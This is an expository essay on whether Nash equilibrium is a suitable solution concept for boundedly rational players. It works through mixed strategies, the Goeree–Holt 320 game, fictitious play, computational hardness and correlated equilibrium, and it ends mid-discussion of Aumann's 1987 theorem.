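# Is Nash equilibrium the right solution concept for boundedly rational players?

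## Games, mixed strategies and what Nash equilibrium asks of players

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each person's result depends on other people's choices as well as their own. Its models, called games, cover poker, tennis, price competition between firms, auctions, elections and arms races. To predict how a game will turn out, a theorist needs a solution concept, which is a rule for working out which outcomes to expect from the game's players, actions and payoffs.

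The most widely used solution concept is Nash equilibrium, a profile of strategies, one per player, in which nobody gains by changing only their own. Antoine Augustin Cournot used the idea in 1838 in a model of competing producers, and the mathematician John Nash put it in general form in a paper that reached the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 1949. Myerson (1999) described Nash's theory as an outstanding intellectual advance in *Nash Equilibrium and the History of Economic Theory*.

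Nash equilibrium is demanding because each player has to choose a best reply to what the others actually do. In games where a predictable player loses, each also has to randomise, independently of the others and in exact proportions. People are boundedly rational, which means there are limits on what they can compute, remember, observe or randomise, and on how accurately they choose. Some theorists think Nash equilibrium still applies despite these limits. Others prefer correlated equilibrium, in which players can act on signals from a common source, and still others build noise, small samples or a few steps of reasoning into their predictions. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly about what a solution concept is for, and both disagreements depend on the exact definitions.

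### Strategies and best responses

A game in strategic form consists of a set of players, a finite list of actions for each player, and a payoff function for each player that assigns a number to every combination of actions. Players choose without seeing the others' choices. Each action is a pure strategy. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, defined a mixed strategy as a set of non-negative numbers, one for each pure strategy, that add up to one. These are the probabilities with which a player chooses each action, independently of the other players. A pure strategy is the special case that puts all the probability on one action. When players mix, their payoffs are expected values.

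A best response is a strategy that earns a player the highest expected payoff available, holding the others' strategies fixed. Write s for a profile of strategies and (s; r) for the same profile after player i has switched to some strategy r. The profile s is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player i and every alternative r,

payoff to i from s ≥ payoff to i from (s; r).

In other words, every player's strategy is a best response to all the rest.

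Without mixed strategies, many games would have no equilibrium. In matching pennies, one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ, so whatever they choose, the loser would rather have switched. *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) proves that every finite game has at least one equilibrium once players may mix. Nash (1951) gives a second proof, which defines a procedure for adjusting any profile. For each action of each player, the procedure calculates how much the player would gain by switching to it, counting a loss as zero, and adds that gain to the action's probability. It then rescales each player's probabilities to sum to one. The procedure maps profiles to profiles continuously, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some profile unchanged. In that profile, each player uses at least one action that earns no more than the player's average,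 so nothing is added to its probability. If anything were added to the player's other actions, rescaling would reduce this action's probability. Its probability is unchanged, so no action offers a gain, and the profile is an equilibrium.

The proof shows that an equilibrium exists. It gives no account of how players would come to play one.

### Minimax play

The theory had started with a narrower class, two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Games whose two payoffs add up to some other constant are strategically equivalent. John von Neumann's minimax theorem covers all these games. Minimax play means choosing the strategy with the best worst-case payoff.

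In one version of matching pennies, the winner gets 80 cents and the loser gets 40. Row chooses Top or Bottom, Column chooses Left or Right, and Row wins at (Top, Left) and (Bottom, Right). If Row plays Top half the time, Row expects 60 cents whatever Column does. If Row plays Top 60 per cent of the time, Column can play Right, which lowers Row's expected payoff to 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 80 = 56 cents. Any other probability of playing Top besides one half also has a worst case below 60 cents, so Row's minimax strategy is to play Top half the time. By the same reasoning, Column's is to play Left half the time.

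In zero-sum games, minimax play and Nash equilibrium coincide. Nash noted that for these games the existence of an equilibrium is equivalent to von Neumann's theorem, and that all equilibria give the players the same expected payoffs. Neither is true of games in general. The link between minimax and equilibrium matters for players of limited ability, because a minimax strategy guarantees the same minimum expected payoff against any opponent, so the player doesn't need to predict what the opponent will do.

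### A worked example

Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, changed a single number in that game. They raised Row's payoff at (Top, Left) from 80 cents to 320. Row's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 320, 40 | 40, 80 |
| Bottom | 40, 80 | 80, 40 |

There is still no equilibrium in pure strategies. From (Top, Left), Column would move to Right, then Row would move to Bottom, then Column to Left, then Row back to Top.

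So both must mix. Let q be the probability that Column plays Left. Row's expected payoff is

- from Top: 320q + 40(1 − q) = 40 + 280q
- from Bottom: 40q + 80(1 − q) = 80 − 40q

If one of these expected payoffs were larger, Row would always play that action, and Column would exploit it. They must therefore be equal, which gives 320q = 40. Column plays Left with probability q = 1/8, and Row expects 75 cents from either action.

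Now let p be the probability that Row plays Top. Column's expected payoff is

- from Left: 40p + 80(1 − p) = 80 − 40p
- from Right: 80p + 40(1 − p) = 40 + 40p

These are equal when p = 1/2, and Column then expects 60 cents.

Although Row's prize for (Top, Left) has quadrupled, Row still plays Top half the time in equilibrium. Column, whose payoffs have not changed, now plays Left one eighth of the time instead of half. In general, if the prize is x cents (and x is more than 40), Column plays Left with probability 40/x and Row's mixture stays the same. A player's equilibrium mixture depends on the opponent's payoffs because it must keep the opponent indifferent. Most people expect players to respond to changes in their own payoffs, as Goeree and Holt's subjects did.

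Attitudes to risk cannot justify the intuition about Row's mixture. Column's payoff takes only two values, 40 and 80, and Goeree and Holt point out that a risk-averse Column is therefore indifferent at the same p = 1/2. Risk aversion does change Column's mixture. Row faces three possible payoffs and, if risk-averse, values 320 at less than its face amount, so Column would have to play Left somewhat more than one time in eight to keep Row indifferent.

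Because the players draw their actions independently, the probability of each cell is the product of the two separate probabilities:

| | Left (1/8) | Right (7/8) |
|---|---|---|
| Top (1/2) | 1/16 | 7/16 |
| Bottom (1/2) | 1/16 | 7/16 |

In a Nash equilibrium, an observer who learns that Row has played Top learns nothing about what Column has done, because the joint distribution over outcomes is always the product of the two players' mixtures. Many distributions over the four cells do not have this form, and advocates of correlated equilibrium see no good reason to rule them out in advance.

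### Two predictions that data can refute

The step that solved the example works in every game. Any action that a player uses with positive probability in equilibrium must have at least as high an expected payoff as every other action. Otherwise the player could gain by shifting probability to a better one. All the actions a player mixes over therefore have the same expected payoff, which is the indifference condition.

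A researcher can test one implication of mixed-strategy equilibrium without knowing the payoffs. *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (Walker and Wooders, 2001) models each point in a tennis match as a small game in which the server aims left or right while the receiver leans left or right. Nobody can observe which way the receiver leaned, or the server's chance of winning the point under each of the four combinations. But in equilibrium the server must win equally often with serves to either side, and those wins can be counted from videotape. *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play* (Gauriot, Page and Wooders, 2023) gives an illustrative game in which the receiver leans left two times in three in equilibrium, and the server then wins 65 per cent of points in both directions. The receiver's mixture equalises the server's win rates, so unequal rates are a sign that the receiver is leaning in the wrong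 proportions.

This also exposes a weakness in the theory. At equilibrium, a player loses nothing by mixing in the wrong proportions as long as the opponent does not react. In the 320 game, Row earns 75 cents from Top, Bottom or any mix of the two, so Row has no direct incentive to play Top exactly half the time. The incentive comes from Column's possible response. If Row plays Top 60 per cent of the time, Column earns 64 cents from Right and 56 from Left. If Column notices and stops playing Left, Row's expected payoff drops to 56 cents. Otherwise, Row still earns 75.

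The second prediction is that choices in repeated play are serially independent, meaning that a player's choice in one round does not depend on earlier rounds. Suppose Column plays Left one time in eight overall but never twice in a row. After seeing Left, Row knows that Column will play Right next, so Row plays Bottom and gets 80 cents instead of 75, while Column gets 40 instead of 60. Each player's probabilities therefore have to be right after every history the opponent can see, not just on average.

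Nash equilibrium does not imply serial independence in every repeated game. When players share some interests, they can reward and punish one another, so past play matters. In an early experiment at the RAND Corporation, Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood had one pair of players play 100 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma (a game in which each does better by defecting, though both would earn more if both cooperated). Nash objected that the pair were really playing "one large multi-move game". He contrasted this with zero-sum cases, where it is legitimate to treat the rounds as separate games.

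Wooders and Shachat (2001), in *On the Irrelevance of Risk Attitudes in Repeated Two-Outcome Games*, studied two players with opposed interests who play a sequence of games, each with two possible outcomes for each player. They showed that, under a mild condition on preferences, every Nash equilibrium of the whole sequence consists of equilibrium play at each stage. In a tennis match, points matter only as a means to winning the match. Walker, Wooders and Amir (2011), in *Equilibrium play in matches*, proved that if each point game has a unique equilibrium, the only equilibrium of the match is minimax play at every point, under a similar condition. The score and the last serve should therefore not influence the next serve unless they change the chances of winning the point. Martina Navratilova planned to think about "that point and that point only" in the 1990 Wimbledon final (quoted in Walker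 and Wooders).

### Kinds of limit, and jobs for a solution concept

"Bounded rationality" covers several different shortcomings, and they damage different parts of the theory.

Computation is the most familiar difficulty in playing a Nash equilibrium. Nash solved a three-player poker game with one-card hands and only two card values, and even that took a long series of eliminations and then a system of simultaneous equations. He expected that anything much more complex might need approximate methods. Finding the equilibrium can take many steps even when the rules are simple. In the traveler's dilemma, which Goeree and Holt ran as an experiment, two people each name a whole number from 180 to 300. Both receive the lower number, and the one who named the higher also pays a fixed penalty to the other. If the other player names any number above 180, naming one less earns more than matching it,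 so 300 is never a best response. Once both players see that, they can rule out 299 in the same way, and so on for 120 steps until only 180 is left, which is the unique equilibrium.

Limits on memory matter in repeated play, where a player who cannot recall the opponent's earlier choices cannot spot a pattern or punish it. Limits on observation matter even when memory is perfect. If Column plays the equilibrium of the 320 game, a Row player who watches five rounds will see no Left slightly more than half the time ((7/8)^5 ≈ 0.51). Based on that sample, Bottom looks clearly better than Top.

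Players may also have trouble randomizing. Someone who knows that the right proportion is one in eight may still produce a sequence with patterns, typically through over-alternation, which is switching between actions more often than independent choice would. People who understand the game can also make mistakes, and they make more of them when mistakes reduce their payoff only slightly. Since nearly every mistake near a mixed equilibrium has a small effect on payoff, inaccuracy may do more harm there than elsewhere.

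How much any of this counts against Nash equilibrium depends on whether it is meant to predict what particular people will choose or to advise them. As a prediction, it is wrong when people play in different proportions or in serial patterns. As advice, it is excellent in zero-sum games, for the reason given above, but rather poor in the 320 game. Row's equilibrium mixture, which plays Top half the time, earns only 60 cents on average if Column always plays Right. By playing Top with probability one-eighth, Row can average 75 cents whatever Column does. That equals Row's equilibrium payoff and doesn't depend on Column playing the equilibrium.

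A mixed equilibrium can also describe a stable state of populations, as in Battigalli's (2026) lectures *Mixed Equilibrium*, where the probabilities are the shares of people taking each action. Suppose that half of all Row players always choose Top and half always choose Bottom, that one Column player in eight always chooses Left, and that strangers meet at random. The outcomes then have the frequencies in the second table, and nobody can gain by switching, though nobody has randomised or solved an equation. Under this interpretation, a population needs much less ability than a lone player does. It fits drivers, shoppers and strangers in a market fairly well, but not two tennis players who face each other for three hours, each watching for the other's habits.

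## The case for Nash equilibrium and the assumptions behind it

Near the end of his 1950 doctoral thesis, Nash gave two reasons to expect players to be in equilibrium, neither of which he published. The first concerns rational players who work out what to expect of each other, even in a game they play only once. The second concerns large populations whose members learn from experience and need not be especially rational. *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), the record of a Nobel seminar, quotes both passages at length. Most later defences of the concept develop one of these two ideas, which make quite different assumptions about the players.

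### A prediction that players could believe

Nash asked what a rational prediction of rational play would have to be like. He wanted it to be unique, and he wanted players to be able to deduce and use it without that knowledge leading anyone to act against it. Suppose a textbook predicted Top and Right in the 320 game. A Row player who had read the book and expected Column to comply would play Bottom and get 80 cents instead of 40, so the prediction would fail because the players believed it. Only a Nash equilibrium avoids this problem, since it is by definition a profile that nobody wants to leave when they expect the others to stick to it. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa made the same argument in their 1957 textbook, *Games and Decisions*.

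At the seminar, the economist Eric van Damme listed the assumptions behind Nash's argument: players actively randomise, they know the game and its solution, and the solution is unique. Uniqueness is the most troublesome assumption. When two drivers meet on a narrow road, "both keep left" and "both keep right" are both equilibria and both pass the self-consistency test, so drivers who reason perfectly can still crash if they expect different equilibria.

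Even with a unique equilibrium, the argument shows only that a prediction everybody knows and accepts must be an equilibrium, not that such a prediction exists. Tan and Werlang (1988) proved a formal version in *The Bayesian Foundations of Solution Concepts of Games*, where the theory predicts one action for each player, and both the theory and the players' rationality are common knowledge. (A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.) They thought their theorem exposed a weakness, because the players have to know what everyone will do before anyone has acted.

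Player 1 has a reason to play the equilibrium strategy only if player 1 believes that player 2 will, and player 2 has a reason only if player 2 believes that player 1 will. Robert Aumann, who introduced correlated equilibrium, wrote in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987) that to many people this will sound like "a plain old circular argument: consistent, perhaps, but hardly compelling".

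### What rationality implies without that knowledge

One way to avoid this circularity is to assume less. Suppose it is common knowledge that the players are rational, meaning that each maximises expected payoff given some belief about the others, but nobody knows what the others believe. In 1984, Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce independently developed the solution concept that follows from these assumptions, called rationalizability. To apply it, we first delete every action that is not a best response to any belief about the opponents. We then delete every action that is not a best response to any belief about the opponents' remaining actions, and repeat until there are no more to delete. The actions left are the rationalizable ones.

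In some games this leaves only the Nash equilibrium. In the traveler's dilemma, each round of deletion removes the highest remaining number, until only 180 is left. Tan and Werlang showed how much knowledge each round requires. A rational player who knows nothing about the other's rationality will avoid 300. If she knows that the other is rational, she will also avoid 299, and each further layer of "knows that the other knows" removes one more number. Getting down to 180 takes 119 layers.

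In other games, rationalizability rules out no actions. In the 320 game, Top is the best response to Left, Left to Bottom, Bottom to Right, and Right to Top. A Row player can therefore justify Top by believing that Column will play Left because Column believes that Row will play Bottom, expecting Column to play Right, and so on. Similar reasoning justifies every other action, so common knowledge of rationality is compatible with all four outcomes. Predicting frequencies of one half and one eighth requires a further assumption about the players.

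### Exactly what players must know

In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) examined what players must know for their choices to form a Nash equilibrium. They began with a simple case in which every player is rational, knows their own payoffs and knows what the others are choosing. It follows directly from the definition that these choices are a Nash equilibrium.

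The harder case is one in which players are uncertain. Aumann and Brandenburger call a player's probability distribution over the others' actions a conjecture, and they count a player as knowing something if the player gives it probability one. Their theorem for two players is this:

*Suppose that both players know both payoff functions, both know that both are rational, and both know both conjectures. Then the two conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.*

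The proof is short. Column knows Row's payoffs, Row's conjecture and that Row is rational, so every action of Row's that Column thinks possible must be a best response to Row's conjecture. Likewise, every action of Column's that Row thinks possible must be a best response to Column's conjecture. Each conjecture therefore puts probability only on best responses to the other, which is the condition for a mixed equilibrium. The proof requires only one layer of knowledge, not common knowledge.

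With three or more players a conjecture is a distribution over combinations of the others' actions, and the requirements are much stronger:

*Suppose that the players have a common prior, and that it gives positive probability to a situation in which everyone knows the payoff functions, everyone knows that everyone is rational, and the conjectures are common knowledge. Then all the other players hold the same conjecture about any given player, and these shared conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.*

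A common prior means that the players' beliefs differ only because their information differs. One of Aumann and Brandenburger's examples shows why common knowledge of the conjectures matters. Rowena and Colin play matching pennies. Matt, whose choice doesn't affect them, can take a safe payoff of 2 or a bet that pays 3 if the pennies match and 0 if they don't. In the only Nash equilibrium, Rowena and Colin randomize evenly and independently, so the bet is worth 1.5 and Matt takes the safe payoff. In the example, however, Matt thinks the pennies will match with probability 3/4, which makes the bet worth 2.25 to him and rational to take. The players have a common prior, their rationality is common knowledge, all three know one another's conjectures, and they agree about how likely each individual is to choose each action. The result still fails because they don't all know that they all know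 the conjectures. Similar examples exist for any finite number of these layers of knowledge.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since players can reach an equilibrium by accident. They are still useful for showing what the self-consistency argument assumes. As an example of how someone might know another player's conjectures, Aumann and Brandenburger suggest a car buyer who knows what statistics the salesman has about how customers bargain, though they add that they don't want to make too much of the story. It is harder to think of an example with three players and common knowledge. Aumann's 1987 theorem, which drops the requirement that players know one another's conjectures, leads to correlated equilibrium instead.

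### Why an indifferent player would mix

Even players with all this knowledge have no direct incentive to mix in exactly the right proportions, because in equilibrium they are indifferent between the actions they mix. At the Nobel seminar, the game theorist John Harsanyi said this could make mixed equilibria unstable. Aumann also doubted that, in practice, serious people would base important decisions on a coin flip.

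Harsanyi had offered an answer in 1973, which game theorists now call purification. If each player's payoffs vary slightly in ways the opponent cannot see, each player nearly always has one best action and takes it, but the choice looks random to the opponent.

The 320 game shows how this works. Give Row an extra α cents for playing Top and Column an extra β cents for playing Left. The extras may be negative, and each is equally likely to be anything between −ε and +ε, independently of the other. Players see only their own extra. As before, p is the probability that Row plays Top and q the probability that Column plays Left. Row does best to play Top when 40 + 280q + α is at least 80 − 40q, and Column does best to play Left when 80 − 40p + β is at least 40 + 40p. So

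- Row plays Top if α ≥ 40 − 320q
- Column plays Left if β ≥ 80p − 40

The probabilities p and q must be the chances that α and β clear these cut-offs, which gives two equations:

- p = 1/2 + (160q − 20)/ε
- q = 1/2 − (40p − 20)/ε

Their solution is p = 1/2 + 60ε/(ε² + 6400) and q = 1/8 + (3/8)ε²/(ε² + 6400). If the extras range up to 8 cents either way, Row plays Top about 57 per cent of the time and Column plays Left about 13 per cent of the time. If they range up to 1 cent, Row plays Top about 50.9 per cent of the time and Column plays Left about 12.5 per cent. As ε shrinks to zero, p and q approach 1/2 and 1/8, the mixed equilibrium of the original game, although neither player ever randomizes. Harsanyi showed that almost all Nash equilibria can be interpreted this way.

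Purification explains why players might appear to be mixing, but it is less good at explaining the exact proportions. In the 1-cent version, Column should play Left when the private extra is above three quarters of a cent. If Column thought that Row played Top 51.25 per cent of the time instead of 50.9, Column would never play Left, and if Column thought 50 per cent, Column would play Left half the time. The players no longer need to randomise precisely, but they have to estimate each other's frequencies to a fraction of a percentage point. It isn't obvious that this is any easier for people of limited ability.

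Another answer is that a player's mixture describes the opponent's uncertainty about what that player will do. Aumann and Brandenburger take this view, as Aumann did in 1987. In matching pennies, each player knows what they are about to do, and the 50–50 mixture is the other player's belief about it. The indifference puzzle disappears because nobody has to mix. But equilibrium then constrains beliefs and does little to constrain actions. If Column believes that Row is equally likely to play Top or Bottom, the beliefs can still be in equilibrium even when Row always plays Top, so counting how often people choose each action would no longer test the theory. Aumann also thought that mixed equilibria look "quite special and rather unnatural" from this point of view, because the players have to act as if each knew exactly what the others believed about them.

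Ariel Rubinstein raised doubts about all these interpretations in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory* (1991). People like to have reasons for what they do, and they seldom use a random device to decide. Rubinstein argued that if private reasons matter to the players, they belong in the model, and if they don't, it is odd that deliberate choices should depend on them. The equilibrium would also be fragile, because if a manager's choice between two prices depends on what was for breakfast, a change in breakfast habits alters the frequencies that competitors have come to expect. A modeller who uses a mixed equilibrium should therefore be able to say what the players' choices depend on. That is a fair demand on anyone who applies purification to a particular firm or tennis player, but it has less force against a claim about averages across many people.

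### Experience in place of reasoning

Nash's other argument, which he called the "mass-action" interpretation, is about such averages. It has the same setup as Battigalli's lectures, in which members of populations meet at random, and adds a reason why a stable state should be an equilibrium. The members don't have to know the structure of the game or reason about it, but they gather evidence about each action's payoff. Suppose that the share of people taking each action has settled down. Players in different roles don't collaborate, so the chance of any combination of actions is the product of the separate shares. An action's average payoff is therefore what it would get against the corresponding mixed strategies. People who have learned these averages will use only the best actions, so every action still in use is a best response and the shares form a Nash equilibrium.

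This interpretation doesn't require common knowledge, coin flips or a unique solution. Its main assumption is that the shares of players choosing each action settle down. At the Nobel seminar, the economist Jörgen Weibull examined this assumption using models in which people occasionally reconsider their choices. If they tend to switch to actions that pay better than average, including actions nobody currently uses, then any state in which the shares have stopped changing is a Nash equilibrium. If they only copy actions already in use, such a state may not be an equilibrium. Suppose every Row player in the 320 game plays Bottom and every Column player plays Right. Column players would earn 80 cents from Left instead of 40, but no one is playing Left for them to copy, so nothing changes. Weibull showed that imitation leads to equilibrium if every action is present at the start and the shares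 converge, and that any state that recovers from small disturbances is an equilibrium.

Reinhard Selten and Peter Hammerstein reached a similar result in biology. In a standard genetic model, natural selection and mutation must lead to Nash equilibrium in the long run if they converge at all. Animals and plants can get there without any reasoning, so the result strongly supports the idea that equilibrium doesn't require intelligence. But like Weibull's result, it applies only if the process converges.

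### Whether play settles down

Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed around 1950 as a way to compute equilibria, is an early model of how play might settle. In each round, every player assumes that the opponent will mix actions in the same proportions as in past rounds, and plays a best response. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that in every two-player zero-sum game the players' average frequencies approach the set of equilibria. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (Moon, 2026) lists other classes of game in which fictitious play converges, including almost all games with two actions each, such as the 320 game.

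For boundedly rational players this looks like very good news, since the rule requires only counting and a best response. There are several catches.

Fictitious play can converge to equilibrium very slowly. A natural measure of distance from equilibrium is the gap, the total that the two players could gain if each best-responded to the other's average play. In rock-paper-scissors the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√t after t rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that fictitious play is at least this fast in all zero-sum games. In 2014 Constantinos Daskalakis and Qinxuan Pan disproved a strong form of the conjecture, which let an adversary break ties between a player's best actions. In 2025 Wang disproved the weaker form with a game in which no ties arise after the first round. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow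 Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, constructed for every whole number k from 2 upwards a game with (k + 1)² − 5 actions per player in which the gap shrinks in proportion to t^(−1/k), and they verified the construction with the proof checker Lean. With 31 actions (k = 5), halving the gap takes 32 times as many rounds. They designed these games to be difficult, so the result rules out a general guarantee of fast convergence but doesn't predict how fast fictitious play converges in ordinary games.

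A more serious problem for the theory of mixed strategies is that only the averages converge. In each round a fictitious player takes the best action against the opponent's past play, so an opponent who knew the rule could predict it. The frequencies of a player's actions can match the equilibrium even when the actions are far from serially independent. Even the averages don't always settle on one strategy. In one of Moon's games, any probability between one quarter and three quarters is an equilibrium strategy for Row, but Row's average never converges to any of them.

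Outside zero-sum games the averages may not approach equilibrium at all. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley found a game with three actions each in which fictitious play fails. *On the convergence of fictitious play algorithm in repeated games* (2024) gives a simple version:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 3 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

Row wants to match Column's number, and Column wants to be one ahead of Row, with 1 following 3. In the only equilibrium, both choose each number a third of the time. Suppose instead that they start at (1, 1) and each responds to the other's past choices. Column soon moves to 2, and Row follows once Column's 2s outnumber the 1s. Then Column moves to 3, Row follows, and the cycle continues forever. Each switch takes longer than the last because there is a longer record to outweigh. If the time between switches grows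 by a factor of λ at each switch, Row's switching condition reduces to λ³ = λ² + 1, which gives λ ≈ 1.47. The share of rounds in which a player has chosen any given number then keeps swinging between about 13 and 59 per cent. Exactly one player succeeds in each round, so together they earn one point per round, compared with two thirds in equilibrium.

*Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample* (Ganzfried, 2022) reproduces the lengthening runs on a computer and proposes random starting points as a fix. However, *Fictitious Play in 3x3 Games* (2007) describes the cycle as stable, meaning that play starting near it is drawn in, so this fix cannot work from every starting point. The underlying problem is that each player assumes the other has a fixed mixture, when the other is also learning. Real people might notice the runs and abandon the rule. Other simple rules,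 based on regret, have much better guarantees, but they guarantee only correlated play.

### Being nearly in equilibrium

The economist David Levine instead defends Nash equilibrium as an approximation. In *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* he argues that no model gets payoffs exactly right, so we should not expect players to do better than "relatively well". In an approximate equilibrium, which Roy Radner introduced in 1980, no player could gain more than some small amount ε by switching strategies. We should then use data to measure how much money people lost by not playing a best response.

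Levine's main example is ultimatum bargaining. One person proposes how to split $10, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. If responders care only about money, they should accept any offer, so proposers should offer about five cents. In experiments, many offer $5. These offers are far from the theory's prediction, but Levine and Drew Fudenberg calculated that players lost only $0.99 each per game on average, and most of that was lost by proposers who misjudged the risk of rejection.

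The two ways of measuring give different results for Goeree and Holt's 320 game. Row subjects played Top 96 per cent of the time, when equilibrium predicts 50, and Column subjects played Left 16 per cent of the time, when it predicts 12.5. Yet given how the other side actually played, Row's choices cost about half a cent per game and Column's about six cents. By Levine's standard, the Row subjects made the smaller mistake, even though their play looked less like equilibrium.

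Levine admits that approximate equilibrium can be hard to refute and not much use for forecasting, because it can allow very different outcomes. With ε at $0.99, it allows ultimatum games in which half the offers are $5 and games in which every offer is five cents. Levine replies that we can tell in advance when the range of predictions will be narrow. In a voting experiment that Levine ran with Thomas Palfrey, individuals often voted when they should have abstained and abstained when they should have voted, but total turnout was close to the Nash prediction. Their errors tended to cancel because extra votes by some people made voting less worthwhile for others. In ultimatum bargaining the errors don't cancel, since a few rejections change which offers are most profitable for everyone else. Approximate equilibrium is therefore most useful where small mistakes by some players don't greatly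 change the incentives of the rest.

### Whether anyone could compute it

*Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) points out that Shapley's example was an early sign of a divide between zero-sum games and others. Computer scientists have since made the divide precise. In a zero-sum game, Row can find a minimax strategy by solving a linear program. Row chooses probabilities that add up to one and maximizes a number v, subject to the condition that Row's expected payoff against each of Column's actions is at least v. Linear programs can be solved in time that grows polynomially with the size of the payoff table.

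In a general two-player game, Row's probabilities must make Column indifferent among the actions Column uses, and Column's must do the same for Row, so the two sets of probabilities can't be found separately. If we know which actions each player uses, finding the probabilities is a linear problem. But with 20 actions each, there are about a trillion combinations of actions they might use. Some methods avoid trying them all, but every known method takes exponentially long on some games.

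In 2006 Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng proved that finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete, building on work by Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou on games with more players. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, but one that may be hard to find. The standard example is a huge network of one-way paths and loops. Given the start of one path, you have to find another end, but you can look up the neighbours of only one point at a time. Another end must exist, but it may be astronomically many steps away. A problem is PPAD-complete if it belongs to the class and a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other problem in the class. Most researchers think there is no such method, though nobody has proved it. Allowing a small error doesn't remove the difficulty if the error has to shrink as the game grows.

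If a learning process reached equilibrium quickly in every game, a computer could simulate it to solve every problem in PPAD quickly. So if PPAD is as hard as researchers believe, no such process exists, whether in one person's head or in a market. This counts against using Nash equilibrium as an all-purpose prediction, and it makes the condition in the mass-action argument harder to take for granted.

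The result concerns the worst cases among large games, so it implies much less about particular games. Two equations are enough to solve the 320 game, and many large games that matter in practice have structure that makes them easier to solve. Checking that a profile is an equilibrium is easy even when finding one is hard. Players may also inherit an equilibrium as a convention, like driving on the left, that nobody had to compute.

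People won't necessarily play an equilibrium just because it is easy to compute. A computer can solve the traveler's dilemma almost instantly, but a person needs 119 layers of knowledge about the other player's mind to reach the equilibrium. Linear programming solves zero-sum games quickly relative to the number of strategies, but full-scale poker has far too many strategies for anyone to write down.

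## The case for correlated equilibrium

In a 1974 paper, *Subjectivity and Correlation in Randomized Strategies*, Aumann dropped the requirement that players randomise independently. For example, two drivers who meet at a crossroads can follow a traffic light that tells one to stop and the other to go, instead of each choosing at random. The light is a correlation device, a source of signals on which players can condition their actions. If each driver, knowing only their own signal, does best to follow it if the other does too, the result is a correlated equilibrium.

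### The definition

It helps to imagine a mediator who draws a pair of actions from a distribution that both players know, then privately tells each player their own action and nothing else. Write p(j, k) for the probability that the mediator draws action j for Row and action k for Column, and u(j, k) for Row's payoff. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if, for every action j and every alternative r,

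Σₖ p(j, k) × [u(j, k) − u(r, k)] ≥ 0,

and the same holds for Column. The sum runs over Column's actions. Divided by the total probability of j, it is the amount Row can expect to gain, after hearing j, by playing j instead of r. Dividing by a positive number doesn't change the sign, so the simpler version is enough.

Nash equilibria are a special case of correlated equilibria. If the players mix independently, p(j, k) is Row's probability of j times Column's probability of k. Row's probability then cancels from the inequality, which reduces to the requirement that j be a best response to Column's mixture. If that holds for every action either player uses, the profile is a Nash equilibrium. A game's Nash equilibria are therefore exactly the correlated equilibria in which the players mix independently. Since every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, every finite game also has a correlated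 equilibrium.

### A game of Chicken

Aumann illustrated the difference in 1987 with a version of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Top and Left mean swerving, and Bottom and Right mean driving on:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Bottom | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

There are three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver swerves and gets 2 while the other doesn't and gets 7. In the third, both drivers randomize. If Column swerves with probability q, Row expects 6q + 2(1 − q) from swerving (Top) and 7q from not swerving (Bottom). Row will randomize only if these are equal, so q = 2/3, and by symmetry Row also swerves with probability 2/3. Each driver then expects 4⅔, and they crash with probability 1/9.

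Suppose someone draws one of three balls, marked A, B and C, at random from a bag. Row learns only whether the ball is A, and plays Bottom if it is and Top if it isn't. Column learns only whether it is C, and plays Right if it is and Left if it isn't. In Chicken, this makes (Bottom, Left), (Top, Left) and (Top, Right) equally likely, and the drivers never crash. Forges and Ray's (2024) retrospective *'Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies'*, which borrows the title of Aumann's 1974 paper, describes this device for a slightly larger game from that paper.

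Neither driver gains by departing from this plan. If Row learns that the ball is A, Column will play Left, so Bottom gives Row 7 and Top would give 6. If Row learns that it isn't A, then B and C are equally likely, so Left and Right are too. Top gives (6 + 2)/2 = 4 and Bottom would give (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. The same reasoning applies to Column by symmetry. Each driver averages (7 + 6 + 2)/3 = 5, which is more than in the mixed equilibrium.

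The plan works only because the signals are partly private. If Row could see that the ball was B, Row would drive on, knowing that Column was about to swerve. A signal that both drivers can see in full only lets them switch between Nash equilibria, none of which gives them a combined payoff above 9⅓.

### Rational players who never randomise

Aumann's 1987 paper gave the concept a second justification, which needs no mediator. His model contains a list of possible states of the world. Each state describes everything that any player might be uncertain about, including what every player does. Players start with prior probabilities for the states and then receive information that narrows them down. A player is rational in a state if the action they take there has the highest expected payoff, given their information. The theorem is this:

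*If every player is rational in every state and all the players have the same prior, the distribution of their actions is a correlated equilibrium.*

The proof starts from all the situations in which Row plays some action j. Row may know different things in each, but j always has at least as high an expected payoff, given what Row knows, as any alternative r. This remains true when the payoffs are weighted by the situations' prior probabilities and added up, which gives the inequality in the definition. The same argument works for every action of every player. The common prior is needed because the inequalities for Row and Column must hold for a single distribution p. Conversely, every correlated equilibrium describes the behaviour of some group of rational players with a common prior.

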